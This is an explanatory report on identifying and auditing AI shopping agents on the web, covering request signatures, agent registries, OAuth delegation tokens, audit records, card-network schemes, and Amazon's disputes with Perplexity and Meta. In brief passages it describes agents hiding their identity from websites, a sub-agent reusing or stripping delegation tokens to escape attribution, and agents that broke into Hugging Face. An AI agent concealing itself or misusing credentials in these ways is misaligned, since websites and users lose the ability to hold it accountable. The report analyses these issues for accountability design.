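The figure also doesn't measure agents, because it counts requests from search crawlers, scrapers and other automated tools, and may miss agents that work through a person's own browser. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, compares agents to smartphones around 2008, when it was clear that use would grow but not how much.

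### The user stays invisible

None of these signatures identifies Dana. Cloudflare's own *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) describes this as a problem, noting that agents act for millions of people while servers see only intermediaries. A shop may have good reasons to want to know which customer is behind a request. For instance, it might need to limit each customer to two filters, but it can't tell customers apart if thousands of them arrive under one signature.

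Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company, role or automated service rather than an individual user, to protect users' privacy. The operator can still look up the user if there is a complaint, and a shop will usually learn who the customer is at checkout.

### Who decides which signers to admit

The protocol lets the shop verify a signature from an unfamiliar firm that hasn't registered with it. But many websites leave this to a company like Cloudflare, which requires operators to apply and comply with its policy to join its list of signed agents. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* also describes minimum traffic volumes and removal from the list when an agent's traffic drops off. It supports the signatures but calls the list both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web.

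Minimum volumes are an obstacle for small operators. If websites start turning away unlisted agents, a new agent may never reach the volume it needs to get listed. New email domains face a similar problem, but a new sender can build a reputation gradually without applying to anyone.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also worries about censorship and cost. In Techdirt's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* (2026), republished from the foundation's blog, Tori Noble argues that websites could use signatures to admit only approved bots and charge them for access, which would shut researchers, archivists and start-ups that couldn't pay out of public pages. Slides for the working group's November 2025 meeting, published by the IETF, predict that websites would block their "opponents". Their examples include a retailer blocking a competitor and a social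 network blocking a group that monitors hate speech.

Signatures make it much easier for websites to keep a list of approved agents that others can't impersonate. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature gives websites no new grounds for blocking visitors they don't recognise, which websites can already do. That is true of the protocol, but the history of email suggests that large intermediaries will eventually use a signal like this if it is reliable enough. However, Google and Microsoft made bulk senders authenticate their mail without making them pay or apply for approval. A website or gateway could adopt the same policy for agents and accept any valid signature until the signer misbehaves.

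Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, instead propose a system that would let websites separate wanted bots from unwanted ones, and limit how many requests they make, without tying any request to a particular sender. Rescorla had been among those who asked the working group to define its use cases first. The group scheduled 40 minutes each for this proposal and the signature draft at its July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026). Anonymous authentication might have stopped the sub-agent after a few baskets, but the shop still wouldn't have known whom to contact.

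Signing also requires an operator to protect a private key, keep its key file online and replace keys regularly. Brian Campbell, another participant in the November 2025 meeting, suggested mutual TLS as a method that takes less work. With mutual TLS, both sides present certificates when they set up an encrypted connection, so one check can cover many requests. But a gateway in front of the shop ends that connection and opens another, so the shop never receives the agent's certificate. A signature inside the request can pass through the gateway.

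For a small operator, publishing a key file is still far easier than buying a block of IP addresses, but getting approved by each large gateway could easily become the greater burden.

### Agents in a person's own browser

Web Bot Auth works best for agents that run on a company's servers. If Dana's agent clicks through the shop's website in the browser on her laptop, it uses her IP address, cookies and login. Loosemore warns that a service may be unable to tell such an agent from the customer.

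These agents could sign too. Cloudflare's first group of signed agents included Goose, an open-source agent that the payments company Block designed to run locally. But it is hard to decide where to keep the key. If every copy of the software contains the same private key, somebody will extract it and sign whatever they like. If every user has a different key, the signature identifies the user at every website she visits. The agent's developer could sign requests on its own servers, but would then see which websites its users visit. Dana could also choose an agent that doesn't sign.

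Loosemore proposes controlling important actions regardless of who performs them. A service can set spending caps, ask the person to confirm anything unusual, issue a receipt and offer a way to undo the action. For the shop, that might mean limiting how much stock one visitor can hold in baskets and releasing it after fifteen minutes. This would reduce the damage from an unsigned agent or an overeager person, but it wouldn't identify either.

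### Identity and intent

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the identity layer now being built will show websites who is sending a request but not whether they should allow it. A scraper that ignores a website's rules can still sign its requests, just as a spammer can pass DMARC.

As with email, the signature lets websites keep a record of the signer's behaviour. By August 2026, Cloudflare's *Everything we launched during Agents Week* was describing a shift in bot protection towards continuous trust ratings, on the grounds that both bots and humans can be good or bad. A rating needs a stable identity, and a signed domain provides one for as long as the operator chooses to keep it. Meunier and Major concede that a badly behaved operator can abandon its address for a new one, and that they designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

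The sub-agent's operator may well be honest and have had a perfect record at every shop until the day of the bug. A trust rating wouldn't have predicted the 300 baskets, but if the requests had been signed, the shop would have known whom to call about the baskets.

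## Agent registries, delegation tokens and audit records

With Web Bot Auth, the shop learns which domain signed a request, but not who was responsible for the agent six months earlier, what Dana had allowed it to do or which other agents handled her order. Registries would keep a history of agents and their owners, delegation tokens would name the agents acting for Dana, and audit records would link what each of them did. A standard for delegation tokens has existed since 2020, but most of the rest is drafts and early products.

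### Registries that copy the web and email

Three proposals reuse parts of Certificate Transparency and email authentication. Agent Name Service (ANS) combines certificates with a transparency log, DNSid pairs a DNS record much like DKIM's with a log, and DigiCert's policy record is modeled on DMARC.

| | Agent Name Service | DNSid | DigiCert's policy record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | An agent's name, version, certificates and registration history | An agent's responsible owner, its keys and changes to them | The agents a company authorises and what they may do |
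| Who writes it | A registration authority such as GoDaddy, at the operator's request | The owner, with a countersignature from the agent's key at the start | The company whose domain the agents use |
| Who checks it | Anyone who looks up the agent | Anyone who looks up the agent | A gateway in front of the receiving company's tools |
| Status in 2026 | GoDaddy runs a registry | Individual draft | Offered by DigiCert, by its own account |

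### Agent Name Service

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) originally proposed a directory in which a registration authority would check each agent, get a certificate for it and list it for others to find. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), ties each agent's name to a domain and adds a transparency log. Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names and certificates. TechAfrica News' *GoDaddy Launches Agent Name Service to Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2026) reported the launch of the company's own registry in February.

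Suppose finder.example, the firm behind the sub-agent, wants to register it. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* describes these steps:

1. The firm submits a description of the agent and requests certificates for it.
2. GoDaddy checks that the firm controls finder.example. For domains registered elsewhere, the firm proves this by adding a record to its DNS.
3. The firm receives two certificates. One is an ordinary server certificate for encrypted connections, and the other ties the agent to a name that includes its version, such as `ans://v2.1.0.stock.finder.example`.
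4. The firm publishes DNS records for the agent, or GoDaddy does so if it manages the domain.
5. GoDaddy adds an entry to the transparency log, and the agent becomes active.

GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* adds that the log holds the fingerprints (hashes) of both certificates.

Every change to the agent's software is supposed to produce a new version number and a new identity certificate. If the basket bug arrived with version 2.1.0, the log would help investigators work out when. But according to *ANS v2* (2026), the IETF's copy of the draft, the log proves only which version the firm declared and when. If the firm changed the agent without registering the change, the log would still list the old version.

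The IETF's *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* lets clients choose among three levels of checking when they connect to an agent. At Bronze, the client checks the certificates. At Silver, it also compares them with fingerprints in the DNS, and at Gold it checks the transparency log as well. Browsers, by contrast, eventually required proof of logging for the web certificates of every ordinary public site. If most clients settle for Bronze, operators will have little reason to care about the log.

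GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* presented the registry as a proof of concept, but GoDaddy's documentation now lists a production address, so operators can presumably register agents. There is little evidence of how many do. GoDaddy's *ans* (2026), an open-source version of the software, had two stars and two copies on the code-sharing site GitHub in mid-June, about five weeks after GoDaddy created the page. Those counts are weak evidence of the registry's use, since an operator can use GoDaddy's registry without running its own.

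ANS looks more useful to the start-up than to the shop. The start-up has to find a sub-agent and can look up its name before giving it a job. The shop just receives requests, so it benefits only if the sub-agent sends its ANS name or certificate with them.

### DNSid

Certificates and DNS records describe the present. Suppose the firm behind the sub-agent closes in March and sells its domain. If a court wants to know in June who was responsible for the agent the previous December, the DNS records will lead to the buyer instead of the firm.

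Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, proposes to keep a history. Each agent gets a domain name and a DNS record, which might look like this in shortened form:

```
_dnsid.stock.finder.example   v=DNSid1; gi=finder.example; ek=...; ku=...; sg=...
```

The "gi" tag gives the domain of the person or organisation responsible for the agent. The "ek" and "ku" tags point to the owner's and the agent's public keys, and "sg" holds the owner's signature on the record. A separate log, which anyone may run, records when the owner issues, revokes, retires or moves the identity and when the agent changes its key. The owner signs the first entry and the agent countersigns it with its own key, so a company can't claim somebody else's agent. The log's operator can't forge entries because it doesn't have these keys.

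In June, the log would show that the agent belonged to finder.example in December and which keys it used. It wouldn't necessarily include the name of the company that held the domain at the time, so the court would still have to ask the registrar. Ihsanullah presents this as a privacy feature, since an agent can operate under a pseudonym until a registrar or a court reveals the owner.

A platform that hosts agents for many users counts as the responsible owner. Identifying the individual user depends on the platform's own records, as it does with the shared signatures of remote browser companies.

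DNSid is an individual submission to the IETF, so the IETF hasn't endorsed it, and participation is voluntary for both agents and the services that might check them. Ihsanullah works for Identity Digital, which runs domain registries, and the draft argues that governance and pseudonymity are strongest when each agent has its own registered domain. This is technically reasonable because separate domains keep agents' identities apart, but Identity Digital also has a commercial interest in the proposal, since it would lead to many more domain sales.

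### DigiCert's policy record

DigiCert's proposal covers identity and also lets a company publish what its agents may do. This description comes from *The Domain Is the Root of Trust* (Dickson, Rodriguez and Trinidad, 2026), an analysts' note from the market research firm IDC that DigiCert hosts on its website. The note lists some weaknesses, but its account of the product is best read as the vendor's claims.

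A company adds a record to its DNS under a name such as `_agentpolicy.finder.example`. The record lists the company's authorised agents, the certificate authority that vouches for them, the actions they may take and the domains they may contact. It also specifies what receivers should do if a check fails. In DigiCert's design, they should end the session.

A gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, does the checking. When an agent claims to come from finder.example, the gateway looks up the record. It then checks that DigiCert's certificate authority signed the agent's credential, that the requested action is on the list, and that the agent's "passport", a signed token, is valid and hasn't expired. If the agent later tries to contact a domain that isn't on its list, DigiCert's DNS service refuses the lookup and the gateway ends the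 session.

None of these checks would have stopped the sub-agent's 300 requests, because its record would have listed "add to basket" as a permitted action. The shop would have known that the requests came from finder.example, but Web Bot Auth already provides that information.

Not every agent action begins with a DNS lookup. An agent can connect directly to an IP address, and a computer that has looked up shop.example once can send it 300 requests without another lookup. DigiCert therefore overstates its case when it argues, as Dickson and colleagues report, that the DNS is a natural place for controls because every agent action begins with a lookup. The control also works only for agents whose lookups go through a DNS service that enforces the list.

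The comparison with DMARC is also too flattering. Many domain owners never moved beyond a DMARC policy of *none*, so DMARC did not solve domain forgery as completely as the note claims. Any receiver can verify an email signature with the key in the sender's DNS, whereas DigiCert's gateway looks for a credential from DigiCert.

Dickson and colleagues expect the records to be hard to keep up to date, because a company with dozens of agents today may have hundreds within 18 months. A record that permits too much defeats its purpose, as happened with overly broad SPF records. They also warn that operators who find the checks annoying may disguise their agents as people or as more popular agents.

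### A log of registrations isn't a log of actions

GoDaddy advertises its transparency log as an audit trail for compliance and trust. It says the log covers each agent's registration, renewal and revocation, so the 300 baskets wouldn't appear in it. DNSid's core log has the same limit. Ihsanullah lists monitoring agents' behaviour among the things DNSid deliberately doesn't do, though extensions could add records of delegation.

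Logging works better for certificates than for agents because issuing a false certificate is itself the misconduct. Registering a shopping agent is usually harmless, and any misconduct comes later, when the agent acts. A registry can help a shop find a firm it already has reason to look for, or learn that an agent's registration has been revoked. To find out what the agent did and for whom, the shop needs records of the agent's actions.

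### Why an agent's actions appear under a person's name

In the original example, the sub-agent browsed the shop's website without logging in. Suppose instead that Dana has an account there and the shop offers a separate interface for software. The start-up's agent would normally get access through OAuth, the standard behind "log in with" buttons. Dana logs in, approves the request, and the shop's login service issues an *access token*, a credential that lets the agent use part of her account without knowing her password. In its simplest form, the token might contain this:

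```
{ "iss": "login.shop.example", "sub": "dana", "scope": "basket" }
```

The "iss" field names the issuer, "sub" names the subject, who owns the account, and "scope" lists what the token's holder may do. The shop's software reads "sub" and writes "dana" in its log. If the agent then opens 300 baskets, the log will list them under Dana's name.

A paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, warns that agents often act indistinguishably from their users (South, 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*). The shop could also log which software originally got the token, as many services do, but that would identify the start-up even if the start-up had passed the token to the sub-agent.

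Many access tokens are easy to pass on because they are *bearer tokens*, which Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares to cash because anyone who holds one can use it. The problem is worse if the agent controls Dana's browser, because it then uses her existing login. South notes that such agents bypass the usual controls on software access altogether.

### Naming both the user and the agent

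OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) has offered a remedy since 2020. It distinguishes *impersonation*, in which the agent looks exactly like Dana, from *delegation*, in which the agent acts for Dana but keeps its own identity. A delegation token has an extra field called "act", short for "actor".

The start-up, at assistant.example, would get such a token as follows:

1. Its agent sends the shop's login service two credentials. The *subject token* represents Dana and what she has approved, and the *actor token* proves that the agent belongs to assistant.example.
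2. The login service verifies both and decides whether this agent may act for Dana.
3. It signs a new token that identifies both of them and sends it to the agent.

```
{
  "iss": "login.shop.example",
  "aud": "api.shop.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "basket",
  "exp": 1796465400,
  "act": { "sub": "assistant.example" }
}
```

The "aud" field limits the token to the shop's interface, and "exp" sets when it expires. The shop can now log that assistant.example acted for Dana.

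The start-up's agent then hands the job to the sub-agent, along with this token. The sub-agent repeats the exchange, using the token it received as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token. The login service puts the new actor on the outside and moves the earlier one inside:

```
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "finder.example",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant.example" }
  }
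```

Read from the outside in, the token shows that finder.example is making the request, that assistant.example gave it the job, and that both are acting for Dana. The login service signs the whole token, so the sub-agent can't remove its own name.

### What one missing field hides

The chain is complete only if each handoff goes through an exchange that records the actor. RFC 8693 makes the actor token optional, and a sub-agent can skip the exchange if the token it received already works. The shop could end up with four different answers about who opened the baskets.

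| What happens at the sub-agent's step | Whom the token identifies | Whom the shop would hold responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange keeps every actor | Dana, finder.example, assistant.example | The sub-agent's firm |
| The new token omits the earlier actor | Dana, finder.example | The sub-agent's firm, with no sign of who hired it |
| The sub-agent reuses the start-up's token | Dana, assistant.example | The start-up |
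| The new token has no "act" field | Dana | Dana |

In the last case, the token is valid and the signature verifies, but the log is wrong. The shop would probably suspend Dana's account, and the sub-agent could keep doing the same thing for other customers. If the sub-agent reuses the start-up's token, the shop at least reaches a company that knows whom it hired.

Tying tokens to keys would make reuse harder. With a method called DPoP, whoever uses a token must prove they hold a particular private key, so the start-up's token wouldn't work for the sub-agent. Flanagan reports that in September 2026 the IETF's OAuth group discussed doing this with HTTP message signatures, the standard Web Bot Auth is based on. It was one of several proposals at different stages, and discussing them doesn't make them standards.

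Under RFC 8693, even when the chain is complete, the shop should decide what to allow based on Dana and the current actor. It should treat earlier actors as information only, which is enough for working out afterwards who was involved. If the shop had banned the start-up, the standard wouldn't let it refuse a token merely because assistant.example appears further down the chain.

### Chains that cross company boundaries

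Here the shop can trust the token because its own login service issued it. South finds that OAuth works well in such cases, where one organisation controls the accounts and the access, but less well when agents move between organisations or keep working long after the user has gone.

If the start-up's login service had issued the token instead, the shop would have to decide whether to trust a company it had never dealt with, a problem ARC also had in email. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft from August, notes that two such organisations usually have no agreement covering the request, and that existing bearer tokens don't let an outsider check that each step narrowed the permissions. For example, Dana might allow one filter, and the start-up might pass on permission for ten. Often only the issuer's own policy prevents that, and the shop has to assume that the issuer applied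 it.

Some steps may not use OAuth. When Kühlewind and Birkholz, two engineers working on audit records, circulated their plans in May 2026, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which one step relies on cookies, API keys or a company's own session tokens. For example, the tool gateway between the sub-agent and the shop could easily use an API key. The shop would then see the gateway's key, and the chain of actors would end there unless the gateway passed it on separately.

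The permissions at the start of the chain may also mean less than they seem to. South expects that as agents multiply, users will face thousands of approval requests and start approving them by reflex. A token would then prove that Dana clicked "allow", but not that she wanted a firm she had never heard of to use her account.

### Records from everyone involved

A delegation token shows who had permission to act but doesn't record what they did. The draft *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agents and the services they contact keep separate records, which an auditor can later join to connect permissions to actions.

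For Dana's order, the records might look like this:

| Type of record | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The app Dana uses | She asks for a filter for less than $40 |
| Delegation | The start-up | The sub-agent may reserve one filter within the next hour |
| Action | The shop | Somebody adds one filter to a basket (300 of these) |
| Authorisation transition | The app Dana uses | She raises her limit to $60 |

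The records all carry the same *trace ID*, a label for the whole job, and each also refers to the record that led to it. The parties pass these identifiers along in web headers or inside access tokens. Kühlewind and Birkholz call this shared information the *audit context*, and it can also identify who is acting and for whom.

With these records, an auditor could name the firm and also work out where the fault lies. The start-up's delegation record allows one filter and the shop has 300 action records under the same trace ID, so the fault almost certainly lies with the sub-agent and not with Dana or the start-up. If the delegation record had allowed 300 filters, the start-up would have to explain why. The order of the authorisation records also shows whether Dana had raised her limit before the agent spent $55.

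The shop's records are especially valuable because, under the draft, services should log the request they received, not the agent's description of it. An agent's log of its own actions can help its developers find bugs, but Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that it can't settle a dispute with an outsider. They want the record store to be separate from the agent, though they accept that one company may run both.

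Two further measures can make a record more credible, and a system may use both, one or neither:

- *Attestation* ties a record to evidence about where it came from. In the weakest form, the agent simply signs its own record. In a stronger form, hardware on the sub-agent's server produces evidence of which software was running, and an independent service checks it.
- A *transparency log* gives a receipt for each record. If the sub-agent's firm registers a record on Tuesday, it can't delete or rewrite the record on Wednesday without being found out.

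Neither evidence of what software a server was running nor a receipt for a registered statement makes a record true. A server can accurately prove that it was running version 2.1.0 even though that version has a bug, and a firm can register a false statement as easily as a correct one. Comparing the record with the shop's own records does more to expose a lie. A receipt also doesn't ensure that anyone reads the record, as Cloudflare discovered with the certificates for 1.1.1.1.

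### Where the audit design falls short

Kühlewind and Birkholz say their design doesn't solve three problems: a service may refuse to record what happened, all the parties may collude, and the model behind the agent may be misaligned. A more ordinary problem arises if one firm in the chain doesn't pass on the audit context. The shop's records would then start with an unexplained request, much as they do today. The agents that broke into Hugging Face wouldn't have sent any context, since nobody had intended them to access its systems.

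The draft is also inconsistent about whom a token's "sub" field should identify. Its text says the user, as in RFC 8693, but its sample token puts the agent there, has no "act" field, and lists the user only in a separate chain for tracing. The examples are explicitly placeholders, so this is a minor fault in an early draft. But if one developer followed the text and another copied the sample, a service that worked with both would mix up users and agents in its logs.

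Privacy is a harder problem, because a trace ID poses the same tracking risk as any other ID an agent shows to several services. The context might also show the shop how many companies worked on the order and who they were. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that people already use similar tracing data to profile accounts and look for weaknesses.

Their suggested protections include different identifiers for each service, encryption that only a chosen auditor can undo, and public logs that hold only a hash of a conversation. Even a hash reveals that something happened at a particular time. A company could also replace the chain of names with an opaque code whenever a request leaves its systems, and keep the key to the code. That protects Dana well, but the shop then has to ask the company to look up the code. If the company is slow, hostile or out of business, the shop has to send lawyers'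 letters again.

### From a declined request to a session in San Francisco

The draft needs an IETF working group to become a standard. Working groups usually start with a "birds of a feather" session, where engineers discuss whether the problem is clear enough and there is enough interest. Kühlewind (2026) requested a session of up to two hours for about 100 people in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request.

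The request's public history shows that the IETF declined it on 6 July 2026 but gives no reason. Overlap may have been a difficulty, since the request listed six existing groups working on related technology, including OAuth and Web Bot Auth. At its July meeting in Vienna, the IETF did hold a separate session on how agents communicate (IETF minutes, 2026).

The IETF gave AUDIT a session at its next meeting, in San Francisco in November. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and set aside 30 minutes, the largest block of time, for open discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter. It allotted five minutes each to talks on use by individuals, use by companies setting up cloud services, and auditing audio and text. Flanagan confirms that the session took place, but it isn't clear whether participants agreed to form a group.

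Much work would remain even after a favourable result. The Web Bot Auth group took about ten months after it was chartered to adopt a first draft, even though it had working software and a large sponsor from the start.

### Who has to keep logs

Some operators may have to keep logs whatever the IETF decides. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically (Article 12). The "provider", meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19). An organisation that uses the system in its work has the same duty for the logs it controls (Article 26). Other laws can change the period.

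Under the original Act, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

The duties would rarely help the water filter shop. Buying household goods isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so neither the start-up nor the sub-agent's firm would have to keep logs under these articles. Kühlewind and Birkholz also point to financial rules, such as the EU's payment services directive, that require companies to be able to trace and justify transactions, but in this case there were only baskets and no completed payments.

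An outsider harmed by a high-risk system has no general right to see its logs either. Under the Act, a provider must give the authorities access to them on a reasoned request, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation. The victim can complain to the authority or ask a court to order disclosure, but has reason to act quickly because a company may be free to delete the logs after six months.

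NIST's draft project on agent identity creates no such duty in the United States, because private companies can generally choose whether to follow NIST's guidance. The project also starts with agents inside a company. There, the same organisation can usually issue the credentials, keep the logs and read them, while the shop has to persuade somebody else to do all three.

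## Shops, payment networks and web gateways as enforcers of agent identity

A small shop can't make an agent's operator sign requests or keep records. Browser makers could force certificate authorities to log certificates, and mailbox providers could force bulk senders to authenticate, because each controlled something the other side needed. Payment networks, large retailers, shop platforms and web gateways have that kind of power over shopping agents, but they have different reasons to use it.

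| Intermediary | What it gains from identified agents | What it could lose | Penalty it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment network | Less fraud and more purchases on its cards | Sales, if its checks reject good agents | Declined payments |
| Large retailer | Control over which agents enter, and on what terms | Advertising and direct contact with customers | A block or a lawsuit |
| Shop platform | Orders from agents for all its shops at once | Influence, if agents decide where people buy | No access through its shops' agent interfaces |
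| Web gateway | Controls to sell to websites | Customers, if it blocks visitors they want | A block, a challenge or a charge |

### Visa, Mastercard and the disputed filter

In October 2025, Cloudflare announced that it had developed the Trusted Agent Protocol with Visa (Cloudflare, 2025). Mastercard was adding the same request signatures, Web Bot Auth, to its Agent Pay scheme, and American Express planned to use them too. A shop can use the signatures to identify the agent making a request. A payment scheme must also establish that the cardholder agreed to let that agent pay, so it links the agent to a card.

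If Dana's shopping agent took part in such a scheme, a purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The start-up enrols its agent with the card network and registers a public key.
2. Dana adds her card and confirms that this agent may use it. The network then issues a *payment token*, a substitute card number that only this agent can use. Mastercard calls its version an Agentic Token.
3. The agent signs its requests to the shop. Visa's signatures carry a tag that distinguishes an agent that is browsing from one that is ready to pay.
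4. The shop or its gateway verifies the signature. The agent can also send details that let the shop check whether Dana already has an account.
5. At checkout, the agent sends the token. The network checks that the token belongs to this agent and fits what Dana approved, then asks her bank for the money.

The signature identifies the agent, and the token is evidence of Dana's consent. The network can decline a payment or cancel an operator's tokens, but it has no role before checkout. It couldn't have stopped the sub-agent from filling 300 baskets, because no order went through. An operator can also avoid the scheme by having its agent type Dana's ordinary card number into the payment form, as she would.

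Suppose the agent buys a $38 filter that doesn't fit Dana's jug, and she disputes the charge. In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. But Dana gave the agent permission to pay, so her bank could decide that the charge was authorised and refuse a refund. If the bank sides with her, it will probably take the money back from the shop, even though the shop delivered what the agent ordered. The start-up made the mistake, but it isn't normally a party to a card dispute, so the shop would have to pursue the start-up separately. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare counts disputed purchases among the costs that agents leave with websites. The 2025 announcement doesn't assign that cost to anyone.

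Card networks could encourage signed agent payments by changing who bears fraud losses. Under their usual rules, a shop bears the loss from a fraudulent online payment unless the bank confirmed the buyer's identity through an extra check called 3-D Secure, in which case the bank usually bears it. If signed agent payments moved losses away from shops in the same way, shops would have a financial reason to prefer them, which would give operators a reason to sign.

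The 2025 announcement mostly described plans, saying that agents built on Cloudflare's tools would "soon" be able to use the new protocols. A year later, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) described Stripe and Shopify as already on Visa's protocol. Both companies handle payments for a great many shops, so they could spread the scheme without much work by shop owners. But their participation doesn't show what share of agents' purchases carry a signature.

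### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has tried to keep other companies' shopping agents out of its store. Its main legal test concerned Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop for the user.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products didn't have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon then tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter. When these failed, it sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

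To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without permission, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damage. In March 2026 a district judge called the question close but thought Amazon was likely to succeed. The judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, but the appeals court paused it before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

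The appeals court cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the court traced a purchase. The browser on the user's computer loads a page from Amazon, and the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for using the page. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that a tool can't itself be the "person" who does so under the law.

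Amazon had argued that servers that direct every step aren't passive. The judges were reluctant to accept this, partly because the CFAA is also a criminal law and a broad reading could expose ordinary users of the assistant to prosecution. They also had to distinguish an earlier case in which the same court had found a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. There, the court had assumed without much analysis that the company accessed Facebook's servers.

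Amazon asked for a rehearing, complaining that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. In its August opinion, the court had said that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

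The ruling is a substantial but narrow win for Perplexity. The court ruled on a temporary order, not the whole lawsuit, and limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws. A footnote leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract. LinkedIn succeeded with a contract claim against the data company hiQ. Although hiQ defeated LinkedIn's CFAA claim over scraping in the same appeals court, a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray note that the case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ.

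### Amazon blocks Muse

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse in the United States as a personal agent that can shop, send email and book travel. Amazon blocked it less than two weeks later. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and cited security, privacy and transparency as reasons for the block. Meta refused, and people who tried to use Muse on Amazon began to see an automatic notice about unauthorised access, according to Kitson (2026), in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

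Both companies have money at stake. Amazon sells advertising to brands that want shoppers to notice them, and it has its own shopping assistant. Meta keeps advertising out of Muse but is exploring ways to earn money from commerce, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Those plans would be worth much less without access to Amazon, the largest online store in the country.

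The Comet ruling may not help Meta. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, each user's Muse agent runs on a dedicated cloud machine that also stores the user's credentials. If that machine connects directly to Amazon, a court could decide that Meta is the one accessing the store. For this reason, Wilson Sonsini advise agent companies to avoid connecting their own systems directly to other people's websites.

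The ruling therefore gives operators a legal reason to run agents in the user's own browser, where they are harder to identify. A website can recognise a signing agent in the cloud fairly easily, but it struggles to tell an agent in Dana's browser from Dana.

### When declaring means getting blocked

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). A shopping agent that follows these terms can look at products but can't use its customer's account to buy them. Amazon alleged that Comet used accounts without identifying itself, and that Amazon couldn't distinguish this activity from a person's.

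The choice comes down to a simple comparison. Let *V* be the value to an operator of full access, *D* the value of the access it gets if it declares itself, *q* the chance that the website detects an undeclared agent, and *L* the cost of getting caught. Hiding pays if

(1 − *q*)*V* − *qL* > *D*.

Suppose full access is worth 100, public pages alone are worth 5, and getting caught hiding is worth −50. If declared agents get only the public pages, hiding is the better choice unless the website detects at least 63% of undeclared agents. If declared agents instead get access worth 80, the website needs to detect only about 13%. These invented numbers illustrate why a website that wants agents to identify themselves should offer something in return. Otherwise it needs very good detection or very heavy penalties, and the August ruling made one of the heaviest penalties less likely for agents like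 Comet.

Blocking bots by name adds to the problem. According to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025), Amazon added bots from Meta, Google, Huawei, Mistral and others in 2025 to its robots.txt file, which lists where crawlers may not go. Compliance is voluntary, so the file stops only bots that use their real names and respect it. It has no effect on a bot that pretends to be an ordinary browser.

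Amazon has a good argument that agents should identify themselves. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* summarises Amazon's comparison of agents with delivery and travel companies, which identify themselves when they act for a customer. Amazon also has to protect accounts that hold addresses and saved cards. If an undeclared agent buys the wrong thing or leaks an address, Amazon's records will show only that the customer was logged in, so it may investigate the wrong party.

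Perplexity replies that an agent has whatever permissions its user has, and that the user has already agreed terms with Amazon. It also accuses Amazon of protecting its own AI tools and wanting to "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI sided with Perplexity in the appeal (EFF, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*).

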